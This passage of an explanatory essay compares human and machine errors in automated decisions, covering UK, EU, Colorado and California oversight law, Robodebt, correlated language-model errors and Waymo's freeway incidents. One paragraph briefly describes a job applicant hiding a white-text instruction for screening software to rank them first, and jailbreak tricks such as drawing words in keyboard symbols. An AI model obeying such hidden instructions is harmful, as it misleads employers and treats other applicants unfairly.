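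The UK has already loosened its rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using software to evaluate someone's characteristics). Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity data. For other data, an organisation with a lawful basis may automate a significant decision if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

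A British employer could therefore let the software reject all 380 applicants, as long as the employer told them and gave them a way to reach a person. An employer that claims the recruiter was meaningfully involved avoids those duties, but it breaks the law if the claim is false.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its report of 14 September 2026, as quoted by Crick, that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee wants a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body. These are recommendations to the government, so for now a British employer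 has to work from Articles 22A to 22D and the regulator's guidance.

### Can people oversee the system?

The AI Act starts earlier, with the design of the software. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and software that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

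- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

Most of this describes a reviewer who corrects decisions rather than makes them. For the recruiter, the first item would include knowing that the software handles unfamiliar job titles badly. The fourth would include being able to reach applicant 143, which is difficult if a filter hides everyone outside the proposed shortlist.

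The Act sets stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The exception is in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. The Act does not set a number of reviewers or a minimum time per case for hiring or benefits systems.

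Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and a deployer whose system helps make decisions about people must tell those people that it is being used. Under Article 27, public bodies and certain private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers' credit, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, and the assessment must describe how human oversight will work. A benefits office would have to do this assessment, but a private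 warehouse company using a system only to hire a manager would not.

It makes sense to divide duties between provider and deployer because a provider can build an override button but can't control how busy the recruiter is. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that deployers control how much time reviewers have and how their productivity is measured. It also describes a common failure of support, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the system may have to justify this more fully than one who agrees. If the recruiter has to write a paragraph to add applicant 143 but can approve the list with one click, the company has given the recruiter formal authority but also a reason not to use it. This arguably breaches the duty to provide "necessary support", but Article 26 does not define support.

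A larger limitation is that these articles concern what the overseer is able to do, not what the overseer does. A trained recruiter with a good interface and enough time could still approve every list unread, and little in Article 14 would address that. Crick cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argued that such policies often assume people can do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. The Act at least recognises automation bias, but it is much harder to get people to overcome a bias than to tell them to remain aware of it.

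None of these duties binds the recruiter's employer yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply in the meantime.

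### Did the output influence the decision?

Colorado's SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs such as scores, rankings or recommendations to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. The law firm Proskauer notes that the exclusions include calculators, spell-checkers and tools that only summarise or organise information for human review. The rules apply when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as work, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that this means the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law applies to organisations of every size, including nonprofits.

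This test is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also covers decisions that a person makes under the software's influence. But an applicant has no way of showing how a score affected a recruiter's thinking, so the state attorney general's rules reverse the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the version adopted on 19 November. Rule 6.2 presumes that the software materially influenced the decision if it produced a rank, score, classification or recommendation about someone and the employer reviewed that output before or during the decision.

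An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). That person also needs to have had enough time, the authority to conduct their own review, and knowledge of the subject. Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output counts too.

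In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the company can probably rebut it by providing evidence of the review. The company cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list. Staney quotes the employment law firm Fisher Phillips on the adopted rules: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

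The recruiter with 400 applications is in a harder position than that manager. She may be able to show that she independently reviewed the few applications she opened, but she can't show this for applicant 143. The draft that Colorado published in August was more explicit about such cases. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), it presumed material influence where an output limited the set of options or set a threshold, as a ranked shortlist does. Under the adopted wording, the company could probably rebut the presumption only if someone had looked independently at the applications that missed the shortlist, or at least at applicant 143's.

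Disagreement with the tool is awkward as evidence of independence, because a careful reviewer working with an accurate tool will agree with it most of the time. An employer that wants a better record might encourage its recruiters to depart from the ranking now and then, which risks adding wrong overrides. However, the rules do not require disagreement, and a record of what the recruiter read before deciding would be better evidence.

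### What a rejected applicant in Colorado can ask for

If the presumption stands, the company must give the applicant a disclosure within 30 days of the rejection. The disclosure must describe the decision in plain language, explain the software's role in it, and set out the applicant's rights. If the applicant requests further information, the company must answer within 15 days. The applicant can also ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that this right does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. Applicant 143's employment history was accurate but the software misread it, so there may be nothing to correct.

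Colorado's statute gives people with an adverse outcome an opportunity for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", according to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations*. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that the statute does not define this phrase, which leaves much to the rules. The draft regulations would reverse the usual presumption about when review is due for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. The reviewer would have to know the subject, be trained on the software, have real authority to override the decision and, where feasible, be independent. The company would also have to suspend the adverse outcome during the review where possible.

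Under the adopted rules, the company must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and the reviewer may not use AI assistance. This ban goes further than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. It keeps the reviewer from repeating the first decision because they saw the same score, but it also keeps them from using a different tool that might have caught the mistake.

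The review could easily come too late to help the applicant. If the company takes the full 30 days to send its disclosure and the applicant replies at once, the review may end 75 days after the rejection, when someone else has probably started the job. Suspending a rejection is more useful for a benefit claim or a tenancy than for a single vacancy that the company needs to fill.

A company that rebuts the presumption avoids these duties, because the software did not materially influence the decision. Similarly, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision with real human involvement. Both laws therefore treat a proper review before the decision as a substitute for an appeal after it. That gives organisations a good reason to review properly, but a candidate wrongly rejected by a careful recruiter has no right to a second look under these provisions. The AI Act's oversight duties, by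 contrast, continue to apply however careful the recruiter is.

### Objections and litigation in Colorado

Business groups objected mainly to the cost and the timetable. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, which the Chamber considered too vague to plan around. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised similar concerns about the timetable and about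 conflicts with existing laws.

The Chamber is right that the cost is hard to judge without figures. In the warehouse example, the company would owe up to 380 disclosures, most of which it could generate from a template. If one rejected applicant in twenty asked for a review and each review took half an hour, a recruiter would spend nine and a half hours on reviews for one vacancy. That seems bearable for a manager's job, but less so for a retailer that fills thousands of hourly jobs. These numbers are made up, though, and the actual cost depends mostly on how many people ask for a review, which nobody will know until the law has been in effect for a while.

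The Chamber also objected in principle to the October draft's presumption of material influence, which applied when the reviewer had seen an output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw said that this "conflates correlation with causation", because a trained reviewer can independently reach the same conclusion as the software. That is true of any one decision, but it is a weaker argument against a presumption. The employer knows what its reviewer did and the applicant does not, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence. Consumer groups, by contrast, criticised the drafts as too lenient. EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

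A lawsuit has delayed enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier law, arguing that the law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violated free speech and other constitutional rights. The federal government joined on xAI's side, and both sides then agreed to a pause. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. It protects what employers do in the meantime even if xAI eventually loses.

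xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. If 19 November counts as final adoption, the deadline is 17 December 2026, but Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted and not yet final. The docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces showed no such request by mid-November. xAI may also have to change its case, since the legislature has repealed the law it originally attacked. Even without the lawsuit, enforcement would be fairly gentle. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

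### California's rules on replacing and corroborating human judgement

California's privacy regulations take effect on the same day as Colorado's law, but their threshold is closer to that of Article 22 of the GDPR. They cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the involvement counts only if the reviewer understands what the output means and how to apply it, weighs it against any other relevant information, and has the power to decide differently as a result.

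The recruiter who approves the shortlist may know how the scores work and be free to change the list, but she has not analysed the other information about applicant 143. The regulations would therefore probably cover his rejection if the company meets a size or data threshold, such as annual revenue of about $28 million or processing the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year. A covered company must explain its use of the technology when or before it collects the data it plans to process. It must also let people either opt out in favour of another process or appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

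In hiring, however, the company need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A ranking tool that generally performs well could meet this condition and still misread one man's job title. He could ask how the software processed his information and what output it produced, but he might have no right to make anyone reconsider.

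SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies only to people who already have a job. From July 2027, Californian employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer has to corroborate the output with other information. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) lists the kinds of information that law firms take from the bill, including managers' evaluations, personnel records, work product, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

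Of these laws, only this one blocks the use of an output when the reviewer fails to find support for it. It is stricter than a right to override, because a dismissal cannot go ahead if the reviewer does nothing. However, the penalties are small (up to $500 per violation), workers cannot sue under the Act, and they receive notice only after the employer has used the system. An earlier bill would have required that workers be told in advance which systems their employer used, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements".

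Amazon's warehouse dismissals show why the reviewer's choice of corroborating evidence matters. In a 2018 letter about a dismissed worker in Baltimore, the company's lawyer wrote that its system automatically generated warnings and terminations over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that a system dismissed anyone automatically and said that supervisors could override it. By Amazon's own count, the warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year, out of a workforce of about 2,500. Under SB 947, a supervisor in such a warehouse would have to do more than decline to override the system. But a personnel file made up of the system's earlier warnings would provide no independent support for the latest one, and a manager's evaluation might add nothing if the manager wrote it from the productivity figures. A colleague who saw the worker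 waiting for a broken conveyor belt could explain idle minutes that the scanner had recorded correctly.

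## How machine errors differ from human errors

The colleague who saw the broken conveyor belt can help because the scanner's record was accurate and lacked only the reason for the idle minutes. If the scanner had credited the worker's parcels to somebody else, the colleague could not have helped, and a supervisor would have had to check the log. Whoever sets up a review therefore needs to know what kinds of mistake to expect, which cannot be learned from an accuracy figure. For example, a recruiter and a ranking tool may each wrongly reject 60 of 1,000 applicants, but the recruiter's 60 might be people whose applications came up late in the afternoon, while the tool's 60 might all have held jobs with unusual titles.

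A fair comparison of human and machine errors tests both on the same cases, as in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022). About 100 people per task assessed 50 cases each, judging whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a photograph showed someone over 21, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. People were right 59 per cent of the time about reoffending and 72 per cent about age. Accuracy varied widely between cases, with nearly everyone getting some right and most people getting others wrong. A machine's error is distinctive if nearly everyone gets the case right, and ordinary if most people get it wrong too.

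The same set of files can provide several other measurements:

| Feature of the errors | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Clustering | Error rates by topic, type of document and group of people |
| Confidence when wrong | How often highly confident answers turn out to be wrong |
| Sensitivity to irrelevant details | How often the answer changes when only the wording, layout or name does |
| Openness to manipulation | How often a deliberate trick changes the answer |
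| Repetition | How many cases one fault affects before somebody corrects it |
| Correlation | How often a model from another maker repeats the mistake |
| Ease of detection | What share of the errors a person finds with the file open |

### Clustering and confidence

Schneier and Sanders described language models' errors as seemingly random, meaning that they did not cluster by topic, unlike a person's mistakes in calculus. In their example, a model was as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to fail at calculus. That example is dated, and other measurements suggest that the errors were less random than they looked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would choose the same wrong option a third of the time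 by chance. On average they did so 60 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 349 models the figure was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent by chance.

This measure shows that errors follow a pattern, which models from different companies partly share. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show directly that errors cluster by topic.

Two studies suggest that people have trouble predicting which tasks an AI system will get wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw how an agent performed on one task and guessed how it would do on another. They guessed well when the agent was a person and badly when it was a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.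 A caseworker who has watched software read fifty medical letters correctly is therefore likely to trust it with a payslip, whether or not it can read payslips accurately.

Schneier and Sanders suggested a partial remedy for models' confidence in their wrong answers, which is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combine the answers. No human expert would put up with this. The method exposes a model that is guessing, because its answers vary, but it can't expose one that is consistently wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 difficult science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared 12 wrong answers. Both gave these answers with high confidence, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude on a scale that runs to 1. All four models in the comparison got six of the questions wrong. The evidence is thin, since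 it rests on so few answers from models that are no longer the latest, and some of the questions may be faulty. But it suggests that repetition will miss some of the errors a reviewer would most want to find.

A clerk who takes a file to a supervisor, or a doctor who asks for a second opinion, gives a useful signal of where mistakes are likely, though people can be confidently wrong too.

### Irrelevant details and deliberate tricks

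A small change in the wording of a question can change a language model's answer. *When LLMs Agree* had to account in its statistics for the models' tendency to favour options in particular positions on a list. In a more serious example, from medical triage, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina et al., 2025) added typing errors, extra spaces or more dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. Four language models then advised patients to manage their condition at home 7 to 9 per cent more often, whereas a nurse would be very unlikely to send someone home because of an extra space.

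Human deciders also respond to irrelevant details, and in law they may do so more than a model. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in the precedent and in how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges responded to sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, while the model responded to precedent. By the usual legal standard, the model made fewer mistakes of this kind, though someone who wants judges to leave room for mercy may not consider the judges' responses mistakes.

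An asylum applicant's chances can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag's study of US asylum decisions, found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 5 per cent. The two groups of applicants were similar, so at least one of the judges must have been wrong in many cases.

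The evidence on fatigue in human decisions is weaker than its fame suggests. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger et al., 2011) found that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, with the rate recovering after a meal break. Critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break.

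Prejudice is much better established. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large companies. Applications with distinctively Black names got fewer replies, and about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the gap. So human errors also cluster, by employer as well as by topic, and applicants can't tell which employers are the worst.

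People sometimes add irrelevant details on purpose. A job applicant might put an instruction to rank the candidate first in white text on a white page, which software can read but a recruiter can't see. Schneier and Sanders note that many of the tricks that get a model to break its rules would also work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or saying that a request is only a joke. Other tricks wouldn't work on people. For example, one group of researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of keyboard symbols. People can be charmed, bribed or threatened in ways that software can't. But a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every other copy, while someone who has fooled one recruiter has to start again with the next.

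### One mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases

A careless caseworker can harm only the people whose files they handle, but a faulty rule in software can harm everyone it is applied to. Australia's automated debt scheme, known as Robodebt, used such a rule. Starting with a pilot in 2015, the government used software to compare the annual income in tax office records with what benefit recipients had reported. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply payslips or bank statements, the system spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, even though entitlement depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

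Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging her earnings over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system therefore records her as having under-reported her earnings and owing money.

Before Robodebt, staff averaged income as a last resort, usually after trying the employer. The new process dropped most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court judgment that approved a class-action settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

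A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of averaging income would not be lawful. The commission also heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

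A competent officer who looked at the woman's file would have seen that her reports and her tax record were consistent, because she could have earned the whole A$26,000 before she claimed. Automation removed that check and applied the rule to everyone. Whether this counts as a machine error is debatable, since people had chosen the rule and the software did its arithmetic correctly. The mistake was easy to see from the outside, and many recipients knew at once that the figures were wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating complaints by early 2017, but the government went on averaging until November 2019.

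### What a second model would notice

An agency might hope to catch such errors by having a second company's model check the first one's work. This helps only if the two models fail on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much it helps. If the first model wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

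p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 forged payslips and checks each one with two models. The first model accepts 100 of the forgeries and the second accepts 50. If their errors are independent, about five forgeries get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, about 25 do. In the worst case, the first model accepts all 50 forgeries that the second accepts, so the first check adds nothing.

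Measured correlations between models' errors are high enough to matter. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with openly available weights, and pairs of models both accepted about 13 per cent of the false claims. They then used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity instead of their text. This lowered the figure to about 9 per cent, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text answers.

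Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so an agency would do better to test particular pairs than to choose models by maker. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models carried about as much independent information as two votes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem.

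In hiring, correlated errors mean that an applicant rejected by one firm may not fare better at another. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate résumés against job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably poor matches whom 20 careful recruiters would also have rejected, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate. But the models' departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated, so an applicant underrated by one model is likely to be underrated by others.

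### What a person would notice

Some model errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If a model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to establish a minimum rate of shared error between models. The method misses any model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one. The researchers also trained a detector to pick out shared errors among the claims that two models had accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as more suspicious 82 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65 per cent on new datasets. Chance would be 50 per cent.

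People may find it easier to reject a machine's errors when those errors are unlike their own, at least under good conditions. In their main experiment, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave 596 people advice from simulated decision aids. Two types of aid were equally accurate, but one erred on the cases people found hardest and the other on the cases they found easiest. Participants made a prediction, saw the advice and then made a final decision. By the study's regression estimates, people who initially disagreed with wrong advice switched to it about 34 per cent of the time when the aid made human-like errors, and about 12 per cent when its errors were unlike theirs.

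This makes sense because someone who finds a case easy has good reason to stick to their answer. But these participants had to form a view before they saw the advice. A reviewer who starts from the machine's output may never find out that the case was easy. The simulated errors were also simple yes-or-no mistakes about a face or a short profile. An invented sentence on page 40 of a well-written report may be just as odd but much harder to find.

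### Waymo and the construction zones

Driving allows machine and human errors to be compared over millions of miles. Waymo runs taxis without human drivers in several US cities, and by its own count they had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The company says its taxis have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a figure Potter cites in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

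*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, found almost the same difference. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the sort that people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison took some work, because companies report scrapes that ordinary drivers never mention. The result varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

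Waymo's cars largely avoid some typical human mistakes. They do not get drunk or drowsy, and they had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving no other vehicle than human drivers did. But in 2026 they repeatedly made a mistake that most drivers would find bizarre. The Washington Times (2026) reported that cars in the Phoenix area drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Seven more cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to the federal road safety regulator's report on the fault, the software might put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or fail to recognise the construction zone.

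Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled the software. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). In July the head of NHTSA, the regulator, wrote to the industry about a wider pattern. He said driverless cars had entered active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (quoted in Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

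Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the Burlingame incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures (quoted in ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, and it suspended its freeway service in other states as well.

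The safety record can be accurate and the ban still reasonable. An average over all roads is a poor measure of the risk in a rare situation, and IIHS's data end in 2024. The incursions injured nobody, so the danger would not have shown up in the injury count until a car hit someone. The risk also falls on road workers, who get no benefit from the taxi ride and had reason to think the cones would keep traffic out.

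The case against the ban is that some of the passengers will now travel with human drivers, who also kill people in construction zones. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, as saying after IIHS published its study that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills many people. Settling the matter would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed freeway lanes per million freeway miles, and how much harm to expect each time. The overall crash figures don't measure either. In the meantime, the order is fairly narrow, since it leaves the cars on city streets and lets them back onto freeways once Waymo shows that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.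 This is close to Schneier and Sanders's general recommendation to confine AI to uses that suit its actual abilities.

### Whether an odd error should count for more

People judge odd errors more harshly. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), Müller showed participants images of people near railway tracks, with highlights on those a simulated AI had detected. Participants' ratings of its performance, from 0 to 100, depended partly on whether the people it missed were hard to see or in plain sight. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants rated the aid with unfamiliar errors as less useful, less accurate and less predictable than the equally accurate aid with familiar ones. When they disagreed with an aid's advice, they switched to it 26 per cent of the time if its errors were unfamiliar and 43 per cent if they were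 familiar.

That reaction limited how much the unfamiliar aid helped people. The aid was right where they tended to be wrong, so it could have helped them more than the other aid. It did improve their accuracy slightly more, but it fell much further short of what it could have achieved. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues connect the reaction to a test proposed by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, under which a system may make mistakes that a person might make but must avoid ones people would find absurd. Choosing software by this test would sometimes favour the system that causes more harm. An error that costs a claimant a month's benefit does the same financial damage whether it is odd or familiar.

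One reason to still give odd errors extra weight in some cases is that existing safeguards target familiar mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments. Suppose an agency's checks catch 80 of 100 familiar errors but only 30 of 100 odd ones. Then 20 familiar errors and 70 odd ones reach claimants, so each odd error in the raw output should count 3.5 times as much. An agency can measure its own rates. The weight should fall as its checks catch more odd errors, and it could drop below one if reviewers find odd errors easier to reject than familiar ones, as Grgić-Hlača's participants did.

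Scale is also a good reason to prefer human errors, though an error count already includes part of it. Suppose staff make 1,000 scattered errors a year, while software has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that affects 100,000 people. The expected number of errors is the same, but an appeals office that can handle 1,000 cases a year could not cope with 100,000 at once, so an agency can reasonably prefer the scattered errors. Software has the advantage that one repair may correct a fault everywhere, which is not possible with the errors of individual asylum judges. But a repair may not work, as Waymo's second freeway halt showed.

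An error also does more harm when the person affected has no way to get it corrected quickly. This lack of recourse often comes from how the process is designed, and human decisions can lack recourse too. Robodebt's recipients needed someone who would look at their evidence and had the power to cancel the debt. An agency that lacks such a person should provide one, instead of permanently counting machine errors as worse than human errors.

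Unfamiliarity seems to explain a good deal of why people react more strongly to machine errors than to human ones, and it is a poor reason on its own. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 594 people about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to identify 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Participants who had read that human officers were the usual method rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the identical human failure at 4.23. Among those who had read that algorithms were the usual method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap was less than half as large.

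The experiment does not completely isolate familiarity. Participants also read that the usual method had been in place for ten years and that the system depended on it, and a long record is some evidence of reliability. The human and algorithmic errors were identical, so the experiment tested how people react to who made a mistake and did not test how they would react to a truly odd one.

People may also penalise a system for failing at a task it was not given. Müller told participants that the AI could only detect people and could not judge danger, but how close a missed person was to the tracks still affected the ratings more than anything else. A railway deciding whether to run driverless trains should assess danger for the whole system, including the parts meant to judge it.

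Public reaction can also be too mild. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, cite evidence that people overreact to crashes by driverless cars and underreact to discrimination by algorithms. In their own experiments, when an explanation revealed that a decision was based on race or gender, participants put more blame on developers and users but not on the AI system. An agency can't rely on complaints to reveal that a ranking tool marks down women, because the mistake is a familiar kind and can't be caught on video like a driverless car's.

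## Calculating whether human review reduces harm

A reviewer who checks a machine's outputs removes some errors and adds others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes sorting review results into four groups: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes unnecessarily, and ambiguous cases that go to someone else. An agency that counts the cases in each group can work out whether its reviewers leave fewer errors than the machine would have made alone.

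### The break-even rule

Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. In n cases, the machine makes en errors and the reviewer removes den of them. The machine also gets (1 − e)n cases right, and the reviewer spoils f(1 − e)n of those. The number of errors after review is therefore

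n[e − de + f(1 − e)],

which is lower than en only if

de > f(1 − e).

Dividing both sides by e gives the share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even, f(1 − e)/e.

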